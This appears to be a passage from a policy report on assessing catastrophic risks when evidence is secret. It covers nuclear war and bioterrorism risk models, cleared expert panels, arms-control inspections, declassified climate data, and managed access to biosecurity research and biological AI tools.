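The National Academies committee did not give a numerical estimate of the risk. In its first report, which used only unclassified information, it concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that expert opinion is often all an assessor has. It advised assessors to be open about their experts' biases and to state their assumptions clearly. It also thought that decision makers might find comparisons, such as which of two measures would reduce a risk more, more useful than an overall probability. The committee was unsure whether the total risk was rising or falling, but thought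 that the uncertainty had grown.

The committee listed seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including accidents, false information, deliberate first strikes, the escalation of a smaller conflict, and the actions of a third party that draws others in. A calculation from near misses, like the one above, mostly covers accidents and misunderstandings. Even a complete list of false alarms would be little help in estimating the chance that a leader who is losing a conventional war decides to use a nuclear weapon.

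Even within the American government, the committee found few attempts to estimate the overall risk, though it found plenty of analysis of narrow questions. Officials mostly relied on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence, or planned for the worst or most likely case. These findings appear in the committee's second report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the public version of a longer, restricted document.

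The intelligence is also incomplete. American intelligence agencies study what adversaries might do, but long-standing rules keep them from analysing how adversaries would interact with American plans. Escalation depends on that interaction. If an American exercise frightens a rival, and the rival's response frightens the Americans, an agency that looks only at the rival will miss the American side of the process. An open panel with full access to American secrets would find better evidence for some inputs, but it probably wouldn't find a finished estimate that it could check and publish.

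### Choosing a nuclear war without the war plans

Estimating the consequences of a nuclear war requires assumptions about how many warheads explode and where. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews what such a war would do to climate, crops and society, as Congress requested in 2020 and 2021. Committee members with security clearances studied classified information on the smoke and other particles that explosions would produce. For the public report, the committee devised its own war scenarios.

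It took open estimates of each country's stockpile and assumed that about half the weapons would be used. Earlier studies had used the same fraction, on the grounds that some weapons would be in reserve or under repair, some would fail, and the enemy would destroy others first. The committee then divided the explosions between cities and other places:

| Scenario | Warheads used | In or next to cities |
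|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 |
| One warhead, as a warning | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are only indicative. The committee warned that a real war could involve more than twice as many warheads as its scenarios, or fewer than half as many. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so a reader can't use them in a risk formula without finding the other two quantities elsewhere.

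The last column matters at least as much as the total, because the main danger to the climate is smoke from burning cities. The war with China uses a fifth as many warheads as the war with Russia but nearly half as many in or near cities. The committee assumed that most attacks would hit military targets, most of them outside cities. It cites a 2019 study of a war between India and Pakistan as the basis for its regional scenario, but that study had 250 warheads hitting urban areas, while the committee put only 20 there. Neither India nor Pakistan is likely to reveal which assumption is closer to its plans.

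Researchers have worked this way for decades. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by an office that advised Congress, chose attacks to illustrate different effects and said they were not necessarily probable. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, thought it impossible to forecast how a nuclear war would start or proceed. But the summary of their study for SCOPE, an international scientific committee on the environment, argued that governments and strategists had discussed the general principles of nuclear planning enough for outsiders to construct plausible cases. In 2001 NRDC, an American environmental group, built its own computer simulation of attacks on Russia, using data on targets, weather and population. Outsiders can evidently make a detailed plan without being able to check how closely it resembles the real one.

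Seeing a war plan wouldn't remove all of the uncertainty, because the plan would list options, and a president might choose none of them or stop after the first explosion. The uncertainty also grows at every later step, from the fires to the smoke, the weather, the harvest and the response of governments, as the National Academies committee emphasised. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout.

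Some of the gaps concern ordinary facts that nobody has measured well. Florian Jehn's submission to the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, published in February 2026 as Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, identifies the amount of burnable material in modern cities as a major unresolved question. Some published estimates imply that nuclear winter is impossible, and others that it is guaranteed. Releasing a government's target lists would not settle this question.

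Jehn also pointed to a gap that looks more like secrecy. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, have predicted milder effects on the climate than most other groups, but their data and code are not easily available, so outsiders haven't been able to reproduce the result. Los Alamos could still be right. Many of the gloomier studies share the same underlying climate data, so they provide less confirmation than the same number of independent studies would. Jehn suggested that several groups run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists do for global warming.

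A chapter from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory argues that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can assess all of them together now or in the foreseeable future.

### The bioterrorism risk model

After a presidential directive in 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security built a model to calculate an overall risk for bioterrorism and compare 28 microbes and toxins. It completed the first assessment in 2006. The model was an event tree, which divides an attack into steps and assigns a probability to each possible outcome of a step. Experts supplied many of the probabilities. The department multiplied them along each branch, estimated the harm at the end, and added up the branches to rank the threats.

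Event trees work well for nuclear reactors but less well for terrorism, because terrorists have goals and may change their plans when they see a defence. Suppose there are two possible attacks, each of which would kill 1,000 people, and the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the one attempted. The government then develops a perfect defence against the first. The expected number of deaths from an attack falls to 500 in the model, because the first attack still has a 50 per cent chance of being attempted. But if the attackers know about the defence, they will all choose the second attack, and the expected number of deaths will still be 1,000.

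This was one of the main criticisms in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a review by the National Research Council of the National Academies. The reviewers wanted the department to model terrorists as responding to what defenders do. They also thought the model was needlessly complicated, and asked for documentation complete enough for scientific peer review. They advised the government not to base decisions on the model until its problems were corrected.

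The government could hardly publish full documentation, because it would give attackers a ranking of threats. But outsiders could not catch errors in the probabilities without seeing the inputs. If experts overestimate each probability in a 15-step branch by just 20 per cent, the result will be about 15 times too high, however detailed the branch looks.

Much of the missing evidence is not in anyone's files. A government may know more than the public about which groups have tried to obtain a microbe, but it has no record of how a group that doesn't yet exist will choose between two attacks in ten years. The 2023 committee on nuclear risk made the same point about intelligent adversaries who adapt, citing the bioterrorism review. Declassification can improve a count of past incidents, but for future attackers an assessor has to try several assumptions about their choices and report how much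 the risk estimate changes.

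## Giving selected experts and inspectors access to secrets

Some of the evidence missing from open risk estimates is in government files. A government can use this evidence without publishing it by letting a few trusted people read it and report their conclusions publicly. Some governments assess national risks this way, and international inspectors do something similar when they check compliance with arms control treaties.

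### Britain's secret assessment and public register

British officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks facing the country. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the latest "external version" of that assessment. It is written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary groups.

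The 2023 edition of the UK government's public *National Risk Register* was the first that officials based directly on the classified assessment, according to its foreword. By the next edition, *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials had begun updating the classified assessment as often as the evidence required, so the public edition may be out of date soon after it appears.

The UK government publishes a score for each risk in its National Risk Register, but not all the working behind it. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent, assuming that up to half the population has symptoms. In earlier editions, the likelihood of a natural hazard meant its chance over five years. If that still holds, the chance over 20 years is between 19 and 68 per cent. A hospital manager can use these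 figures to decide to prepare, but a scientist who thinks the published likelihood should be 3 per cent has little of the reasoning to examine or challenge.

The register covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents and natural hazards. The 2026 edition added cyber-attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government evidently thinks it can name and score an attack without giving attackers much help.

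The arrangement failed badly before COVID-19. The 2017 register listed up to 750,000 possible deaths in Britain from a flu pandemic, but only up to 100 from an outbreak of a new infectious disease. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people there. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that planners had relied too heavily on a single flu scenario, and it recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge them.

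Spotting that mistake didn't require a clearance, because SARS had killed almost 800 people worldwide in 2003 and scientists had studied it thoroughly. The wrong number was even in the public register, but outsiders couldn't see how officials had arrived at it.

Officials could publish more of their method without revealing secrets. The UK Health Security Agency's public *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) uses techniques developed for the classified assessment to examine health threats over the next five years.

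### An American assessment without secrets

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires a regular assessment of threats to human civilisation such as pandemics and nuclear war. An earlier draft, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have drawn on secret evidence by putting the Director of National Intelligence on the committee supporting the assessment, calling for a review of how well intelligence agencies could detect such threats, and requiring an unclassified report that could include a classified annex.

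None of this is in the final law, which is now part of *Title 6—Domestic Security* in the federal code. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to four of its committees within a year and then every ten years, but didn't say whether the report should be public or secret. The annex mentioned in the law is a plan for looking after civilians in a disaster. The Secretary has to coordinate with senior designees of the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others, and may include the intelligence agencies. So the law allows a secret annex but doesn't encourage one.

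The Department of Homeland Security gave the first assessment to RAND, a research organisation that runs a homeland security centre for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed only "unclassified, nonsensitive literature". The government could have given RAND access to its files, but it published an assessment that any university could have written. In earlier work for the same department, RAND says it published a method for comparing threats but did not release the companion volume, which summarised the threats, to the general public.

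The assessment shows how much the public evidence varies between hazards. Willis and colleagues could estimate that an asteroid big enough to devastate a city strikes about once a century. The estimates they found for the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens.

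They focused on describing how each disaster could unfold and which steps scientists understand, rather than on estimating probabilities. The evidence was too thin for many of the hazards, and they thought that comparing such different processes by a single number would be more misleading than useful. They also argued that the true probability of a nuclear war is unknowable. If so, reading every secret file would narrow the range of estimates but not reveal the true probability.

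Readers can catch mistakes in work based on public sources. Willis and colleagues list the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as 0.01 per cent. But in his book *The Precipice*, Ord put it at about one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. Someone seems to have misplaced a decimal point, as anyone with the book can see. If the number had come from a secret briefing, nobody outside the project could have checked it.

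The National Academies' committee on nuclear risk methods received such briefings. Its public reference lists include a briefing that four members of the Joint Staff gave at the Pentagon on 29 August 2022 (National Academies) and slides on nuclear planning from US Strategic Command (National Academies). Readers can see that these briefings took place but can't look up what they contained. Under the IPCC's rules, the committee would have had to supply copies to any reviewer who asked.

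Even the status of the committee's full report is confusing. The title refers to a "CUI version". CUI, or controlled unclassified information, is sensitive material that is not classified, but the National Academies also describe the full report as classified. They published a short public version in 2023 and an expanded one in 2024. The expansion suggests that the first version left out material that was safe to release, so it can be worth asking again for withheld material.

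### Inspectors who keep secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, to check that nobody is diverting material to make bombs. Each country gives the agency its records of nuclear material and the designs of its plants, and inspectors add their own measurements. Under the standard agreement, the agency may not publish this information or give it to other governments, though it can tell its 35-country Board of Governors what the board needs to know. Within the agency, only staff who need the information may see it. The public mostly gets the agency's conclusions, for example that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful use.

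Other governments usually accept these conclusions without seeing the plant designs, because the question is narrow, the inspectors took many of the measurements themselves, and the agency employs people from many countries. A panel estimating the risk of nuclear war would have a much vaguer question and would depend on other people's records.

The system works less well when a country doesn't cooperate. Governments can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. The system also works less well when the evidence comes from spies. In the 2000s several governments told the agency about documents suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead. The agency complained in 2008 that it couldn't give Iran copies of some of them, because the governments had only shown them to the agency or hadn't given it permission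 to share them. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency was asking Iran to answer evidence that Iran couldn't properly examine, and outsiders couldn't judge either side's case.

The agency restricts access even further for information that could help someone build a bomb. When Libya gave up its secret weapons programme, it had drawings of a nuclear warhead. In January 2004 the agency had specialists from nuclear-weapon states examine them, which avoided the problem with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency then put the drawings under seal, and they went to the United States for storage. This seems the right way to treat a blueprint, because the rest of the world needed to know that Libya had the drawings and had given them up, but not what was in them.

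The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a more elaborate system. Member states declare their chemical facilities and can label what they submit as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff see only what their work requires and sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. During an inspection, a state may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. But the OPCW routinely gives its members the information they need to be confident that others are complying, including each other's declarations, while the IAEA's members get much less. An OPCW member can therefore compare a rival's declaration with what its own intelligence agencies know, which gives the rival a reason to be honest.

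The OPCW also has tests repeated in secret. It sends samples and control samples to at least two approved laboratories in different countries without telling them which are which. This prevents a single careless or biased laboratory from deciding the result, even though the public can't rerun the analysis.

The OPCW has been less successful at handling disagreement among its own staff. In April 2018, dozens of people died in a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding team found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector leaked. The inspector thought that someone had probably placed the two gas cylinders at the site by hand, which would have been evidence that the Syrian air force was not responsible.

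An OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had broken the secrecy rules, and the organisation's head said the evidence didn't support their views. Russia used the leak to attack the whole investigation. In January 2023 a second OPCW team, which had done more work on the physics, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

The engineer was probably wrong, but a reader in 2019 couldn't tell whether he was a whistleblower or mistaken, because the OPCW had not published his argument with a reply. The secrecy rules didn't keep his dissent secret for long, and they made an ordinary technical disagreement look like a cover-up.

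### Iraq's declaration of 2002

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of its weapons programmes, about 12,000 pages long. All 15 members of the Security Council had expected a copy, but the United States took the Council's copy and duplicated it for the other four permanent members. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ten elected members received an edited version of roughly 3,500 pages about ten days later. Syria, one of the ten, protested.

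There was good reason to edit the declaration, because it described how Iraq had tried to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and parts of it could have helped another country do the same. Much of what the elected members did not see was supporting material, and much of the declaration repeated what Iraq had told inspectors in the 1990s.

But the editors also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The inspectors wanted to protect these companies as useful sources of information, and many of the companies were based in powerful countries that the list would have embarrassed. A German newspaper published many of the names within days. Elected members could not tell from the edited text how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only embarrassing.

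Each elected member's vote counted as much towards a majority as a permanent member's, but the ten elected members faced a decision about war with less evidence than the other five. Those five still disagreed after seeing the full declaration. The United States and Britain concluded that Iraq was still hiding weapons, while France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue. A panel that pushes for full access should expect its members to keep disagreeing after they get it.

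The Council closed the inspection body in June 2007 and told the Secretary-General to keep strict control of any of its files that might help someone make weapons or that a government had supplied in confidence. Shortly before, the inspectors had published a long history of Iraq's weapons programmes with the sensitive parts removed. Researchers can learn a lot from it, but they can't check it against most of the documents it was based on.

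An international archive may be harder to open than a national one. If a historian asks the American government for an old file, officials can decide that the secret no longer matters. A file in the inspectors' archive might combine an Iraqi laboratory record, a tip from a German company and a British intelligence report. Releasing it would require the informants' consent and a judgment about whether the laboratory record was still dangerous. The people best able to make that judgment lost their jobs when the Council closed the inspection body. Before a new panel collects anything, it should decide who will review its files and how soon.

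### Members who know less than their colleagues

A panel of cleared experts would face a worse version of the Security Council's problem. Governments grant clearances mostly to their own citizens, so an American member might read American files and a Russian member Russian ones, while a Kenyan member might see no classified files at all. The American and the Russian couldn't discuss what they had read with each other. A chapter on false alarms would then rely on accounts from several small groups that had each seen different evidence, and most members would have to take all of those accounts on trust.

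Governments could reduce the inequality by sharing secrets that aren't information hazards. France, for example, could let the Kenyan member read its log of false alarms in a guarded room in Paris after she signed a nondisclosure agreement. NATO's members already share secrets under common rules, but they are allies, and rivals would be much less willing. SAGO's experience in asking for intelligence on the origins of COVID-19 suggests that even friendly governments may refuse.

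The members without access could also choose who gets it. If the whole panel nominated the readers and wrote the questions they had to answer, a government would have less opportunity to pick people who would tell it what it wanted to hear. The government could still refuse to clear a nominee, but the panel could publish the refusal.

### Experts who depend on a clearance

A government can withdraw an expert's security clearance. In October 1949 a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, secretly advised the American government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022,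 55 years after his death.

Most cleared experts never face anything like this, but someone whose job requires a clearance has a lot to lose from annoying the people who issue it, and that can make them careful without any threat. Governments also tend to clear people who already work on defence, and these people may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Readers of a public report would not be able to see either effect.

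Experts with security clearances sometimes embarrass their sponsors. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that chooses its own members, has advised the American government on secret technical questions since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. JASON reported in its public summary that most types would last at least 100 years, much longer than the government had assumed. This weakened the case for a large factory to make new ones.

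JASON's members had some protection because most held university posts and did not depend on the work for their living, but the group as a whole was more vulnerable. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON, and the group survived because another agency agreed to take over. An international panel would be safer if its members' salaries came from universities or a common fund, and if no single government could end the project by withdrawing.

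### Findings that outsiders can't replicate

If outsiders can't see the evidence, a second cleared team could read the same files without talking to the first. The CIA tried a version of this in 1976, when it gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, the intelligence on Soviet forces that its own analysts were using. Team B reached much more alarming conclusions than the analysts did, and several of those conclusions turned out to be exaggerated.

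The organisers had deliberately chosen people with a pessimistic view of Soviet intentions, so the exercise was a poor test of the evidence. It did show that experts could read the same files and disagree, which a single team's report might have hidden. Agreement between two cleared teams would give a panel much stronger evidence if people with different views had chosen the teams' members. Even then, both teams would miss anything that was not in the files.

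The cleared readers should also be able to disagree in public. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its dissent in the estimate, arguing that the evidence didn't make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The public version released that month left out this dissent and many of the caveats. Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but few did.

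Publishing the experts' votes is an easy remedy. When the American biosecurity board published its vote on the bird flu paper, for instance, outsiders learned that a third of its members were unconvinced. Dissenters could also publish their reasons after a security review, with a right to appeal if officials cut too much.

Readers should also be able to see where officials have removed text. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of Parliament who examine the intelligence agencies, prints three asterisks wherever it has removed secret text. But the committee can't publish a report until the Prime Minister confirms that it contains nothing harmful. The committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, well after a general election. A panel would need a deadline for the security review, or a government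 could win an argument by delaying the review.

### Leaks

Governments have good reason to worry about leaks. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, GAO, found that the agency checking how contractors protect classified information carries out less than 40 per cent of its required inspections. It also reports that the agency recorded 815 security violations in the 2025 fiscal year. Most were not known leaks. About 59 per cent were cases in which classified information ended up on an unclassified computer system, and 6.5 per cent, or roughly 53, involved an access breach or unauthorised disclosure (GAO). A new international panel should expect similar problems, since American contractors have them even under rules that their own government enforces.

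Foreign spies would take an interest too. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, and expelled them.

Governments sometimes use inspections to spy. In the 1990s national governments lent the UN many of its inspectors in Iraq. In early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover for its own eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and was partly right. The body that replaced them later that year made its inspectors UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. A panel would need the same rule, because a state that showed a file to foreign scientists would expect the scientists' governments to ask them about it.

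Rotating the readers would help with some of the other objections. New people are more likely to notice a shared assumption, and more countries could take part. But rotation makes leaks more likely, because people who leave the panel still remember what they read. Suppose each person who has read a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any given year. If the same ten people serve for ten years, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. If the panel replaces all ten every two years, 50 people will have read the secret by the end of the ten years, and the chance is about 26 per cent.

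The extra risk is easy to accept for a log of old false alarms, since a leak would do little harm and new readers could catch mistakes. A risk panel has no need to see a weapon design, for which the extra risk would be hard to accept. Current alert procedures and weaknesses in biodefence are more difficult cases. A government might reasonably limit access to a few long-serving readers, and the panel would then have to tell the public that nobody else had checked their work.

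## Sharing findings without sharing the dangerous details

A government that won't release a secret file may still publish something made from it, such as a blurred photograph or a table of totals. Scientists with hazardous findings can delay publication until defenders have fixed the problem, or give the details only to people with a good reason to see them. Physicists have designed a test that lets an inspector check whether a nuclear warhead is genuine without recording its secret design.

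### Spy photographs and submarine sonar

In 1992 the CIA set up a group of about 70 environmental scientists, gave them high-level clearances and asked what its satellites and archives could add to the study of the Earth. The group later took the name MEDEA, to go with JASON. Baker and Zall, who worked on the program from beginning to end, tell its story in *The MEDEA Program* (2020).

On the group's advice, President Clinton released more than 800,000 photographs from the earliest spy satellites in February 1995. They dated back to 1960, giving scientists 12 more years of images than Landsat, the civilian programme that began in 1972. Images from newer satellites were harder to release because a sharp picture reveals a satellite's capabilities to rivals. The intelligence agencies reduced those images to a resolution of one metre, which is still enough to track meltwater ponds spreading across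 a piece of sea ice. Engineers also developed a process to stop anyone from restoring the original detail.

The scientists needed clearances to work out what to ask for. Most of the archive showed military targets, which are of little use for studying forests or glaciers. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall, a CIA officer, that he couldn't judge the images' value for oceanography without seeing some that showed the ocean. The agencies then took about 1,800 pictures of places they would normally have ignored.

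MEDEA lost its funding around 2001, but nobody cancelled its request for pictures of Arctic ice, and the satellites kept taking them for eight years. On 15 July 2009 the National Academies urged the government to release images of this kind, and the government did so the same day, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Declassified Ice Photos Document Climate Change* (2009). The images can't have needed much further study, so scientists had probably been waiting for somebody to decide.

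Submarines had measured Arctic ice from below with sonar. These measurements are sensitive because their locations reveal where the submarines were. The US Navy approved the release of data only from a swath of ocean roughly between Alaska and the North Pole, which became known as the "Gore Box" after Vice President Al Gore (NSF, 1998). A navy could also round off the date and position of each reading, since scientists comparing ice across decades don't need to know the hour it was measured.

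Baker and Zall report that researchers used the released submarine measurements, which cover about 38 per cent of the Arctic Ocean, to show that average ice thickness fell from 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008. The measurements leave out most of the ocean, and the Navy chose which part to release. Later data have a similar limitation. Scientists gave the Navy a list of measurements they wanted, which crews were to collect when they had time on secret missions, but Scientific American reports that security rules prevented anyone from planning the research in advance.

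Russia, whose archives then held 85 per cent of all observations of the Arctic Ocean, also supplied more than 1.4 million winter observations for joint atlases under an agreement with the United States. Together with newly released American observations, these more than doubled the data available to American scientists. Each government gave something up and got something useful in return. A risk panel would find it harder to offer such an exchange.

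The Navy released its satellite measurements of the sea surface one region at a time. It began in 1990 with a band of ocean around Antarctica, extended the release to everything south of 30° south in 1992, and later published the rest. Releasing data in stages lets an agency see whether any harm follows, but it also makes people wait. Marcia McNutt, who led a research voyage across the South Pacific in the early 1990s, told Baker that without the data her team was "honestly hunting in the dark".

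### When a blurred version is enough

Blurring works best when scientists and the government care about different facts in the same record. Climate researchers wanted to know about ice, and the Navy wanted to hide its submarines. The same might be true of a log of false missile warnings. An assessor needs to know how often false alarms happen and how far each one gets before somebody catches it, while an air force mostly needs to hide which signals fooled which sensors. A table of alarms by decade and seriousness might satisfy both.

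Blurring the details wouldn't work for targets, because the assessor wants the secret itself. A target list vague enough to be useless to an enemy may also be too vague to show how many cities would burn. Blurring doesn't protect rare events very well either. If a government reported one serious bomb accident in North Carolina in the 1960s but left out the day, readers could still recognise it as Goldsboro.

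Tables that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a government reports 40 false alarms across all its radar stations, and another table gives 31 for all the stations except one. Anyone can subtract and find that the remaining station had nine. Somebody therefore has to keep track of everything the government has released, including releases by other departments.

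Outsiders could check MEDEA's material by visiting a glacier or comparing the ice measurements with those from civilian satellites. Nobody outside the air force can check its count of false alarms, so a table of them would be only as reliable as the people who compiled it. A panel might still accept the table if a second cleared team had checked it.

### Fixing a weakness before describing it

Hazardous findings often come from researchers who want to publish. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In 2023 the Paraphrase Project, led by Microsoft, found in computer studies that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that this software missed.

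Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had prepared the work as a case study for a workshop that October. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an official from the US National Security Council told him there that he probably didn't want to distribute the paper. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the team then borrowed a practice from computer security. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, and doesn't make the flaw public until the company has released a fix.

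The team worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the screening software. The Tech reports that the systems of four companies at first let through virtually all of the altered sequences, and that the repaired versions caught almost all of the potentially dangerous ones. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. If most wouldn't have worked, the original weakness was less serious than it looked, although the repair would still be worth having.

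Keeping quiet had a risk of its own, because somebody else could have found the weakness in the meantime. Suppose the chance of a malicious person finding it was 2 per cent a month. Over ten months the chance would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. Announcing the weakness on the first day would have told every such person about it while the software was still broken, so the delay was clearly better. But this depended on a repair being possible and on the right people working on it. In the case of botulinum toxin H, withholding the sequence slowed down the laboratories that could have shown that an antitoxin already worked.

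### A paper with locked parts

After the repair, Horvitz's team still had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted less disclosed. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The objection was reasonable, since readers need the details to tell a responsible summary from a mistaken one.

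*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) came out in October 2025 with some of its data and software withheld. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the restricted material and releases it only to vetted users, an arrangement called managed access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers requesting access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

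IBBIS can make material public once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement permanently. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq left an archive without anyone qualified to decide what could be released, and the endowment should make that less likely here. However, the company behind the study has paid the organisation that decides who may check it. An independent committee reduces this problem, and publishing the number of requests it refuses, with reasons, would reduce it further.

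Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In 2012 the American government couldn't set up anything similar in time for the bird flu papers. The Paraphrase team had a much easier problem because the few companies that most needed the details already had them.

A panel with the IPCC's rules could probably cite a paper like this one, because the panel's reviewers could apply to see the restricted parts without a government clearance. The panel would have to change the rule that lets any reviewer get a copy of an unpublished source on request. It would also need to know whether a reviewer who found an error in the restricted data could say so publicly. If a confidentiality agreement prevented her from explaining the error, readers would be in the same position as those who saw the leaked OPCW assessment of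 Douma without a reply.

### Different access for different tools

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a more general system for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. They want developers to sort AI tools trained on biological data into four levels according to how much a malicious user could do with them. A developer can release the whole model, or keep it on a computer it controls and let people send requests to it. The rules are looser for hosted access, because the developer can watch for suspicious requests and keep its safeguards in place:

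| Level of risk | Who may have the whole model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

For a low-risk model, the developer might only check that the user belongs to a recognised institution. For a high-risk model, it would also look at the user's project plans. Developers can't take back a whole model once they have released it, though, and users can remove its safeguards.

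Hosting a model can also make it available to more people. A scientist with no powerful computer and little programming experience can't do much with a freely downloadable model, but she may be able to use one through a website. Carter and Butchello therefore think that hosted access can be fairer as well as safer. This seems right for ordinary use, but hosted access is less helpful to someone who wants to find out how a model works or whether its developer has described it honestly.

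The weakest part of the framework is deciding which level a tool belongs to. Carter and Butchello admit that nobody has established best practices for this. A proper assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes succeed and fail, and most developers don't have them. The framework is based on interviews, case studies and a workshop, so nobody yet knows whether two developers would put the same tool at the same level. A developer might also prefer a lower level because more people would use its work.

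Similar grades could apply to biological data. Someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model, so restricting the model achieves little if the data is public. Carter and Butchello point out that a developer with unpublished data can control access to the data instead. Biologists already accept some controls of this kind. People who want human genetic data usually have to meet strict conditions, mostly to protect patients' privacy. GISAID, a database of genomes from flu and other viruses, requires users to register and accept its terms.

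Most biological data could stay completely open under such a system, with registration for some of it and closer vetting for a small remainder. The controls wouldn't help with data that people have already copied. They could also give a health ministry that wants to hide an outbreak another excuse, that its virus sequences are too dangerous to share, which WHO would find harder to dispute than a plain refusal. Published criteria, applied by a committee outside the ministry, would make the excuse harder to use.

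### Harmless substitutes

Researchers can sometimes avoid creating dangerous details by testing something harmless instead. To find out how often laboratory workers contaminate themselves when they take off their protective clothing, a trainer can cover the clothing with a powder that glows under ultraviolet light. The powder is a safe proxy for a virus. Anyone can repeat the test and publish the results, and an assessor can use them in an estimate of how often accidents happen. (Developers of AI models use harmless tasks in a similar way.)

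Assessors can learn from a safe proxy only about the properties it shares with the real thing. The powder shows where a worker's hands went, but not how much virus would have survived there or whether it would have infected anyone. Assessors need separate evidence about survival and infection. Sometimes only the dangerous experiment could provide it, and then the estimate has to remain uncertain. The Paraphrase team accepted that uncertainty when it relied on computer predictions rather than making the proteins.

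Nuclear physicists use proxies as well. The British Test Object, which weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment, is a set of nested shells of tungsten, steel, plastic and other ordinary materials, about 19 centimetres across. It contains no nuclear material, so a university can publish everything about it, and researchers used it in place of a warhead when they designed a new kind of inspection.

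### Is it really a warhead?

American and Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are big and easy to recognise. A future treaty might require each country to dismantle warheads, including those in storage. An inspector would then have to decide whether a sealed container held a real warhead. Measuring the radiation that comes through the container would answer the question but could also reveal the warhead's design.

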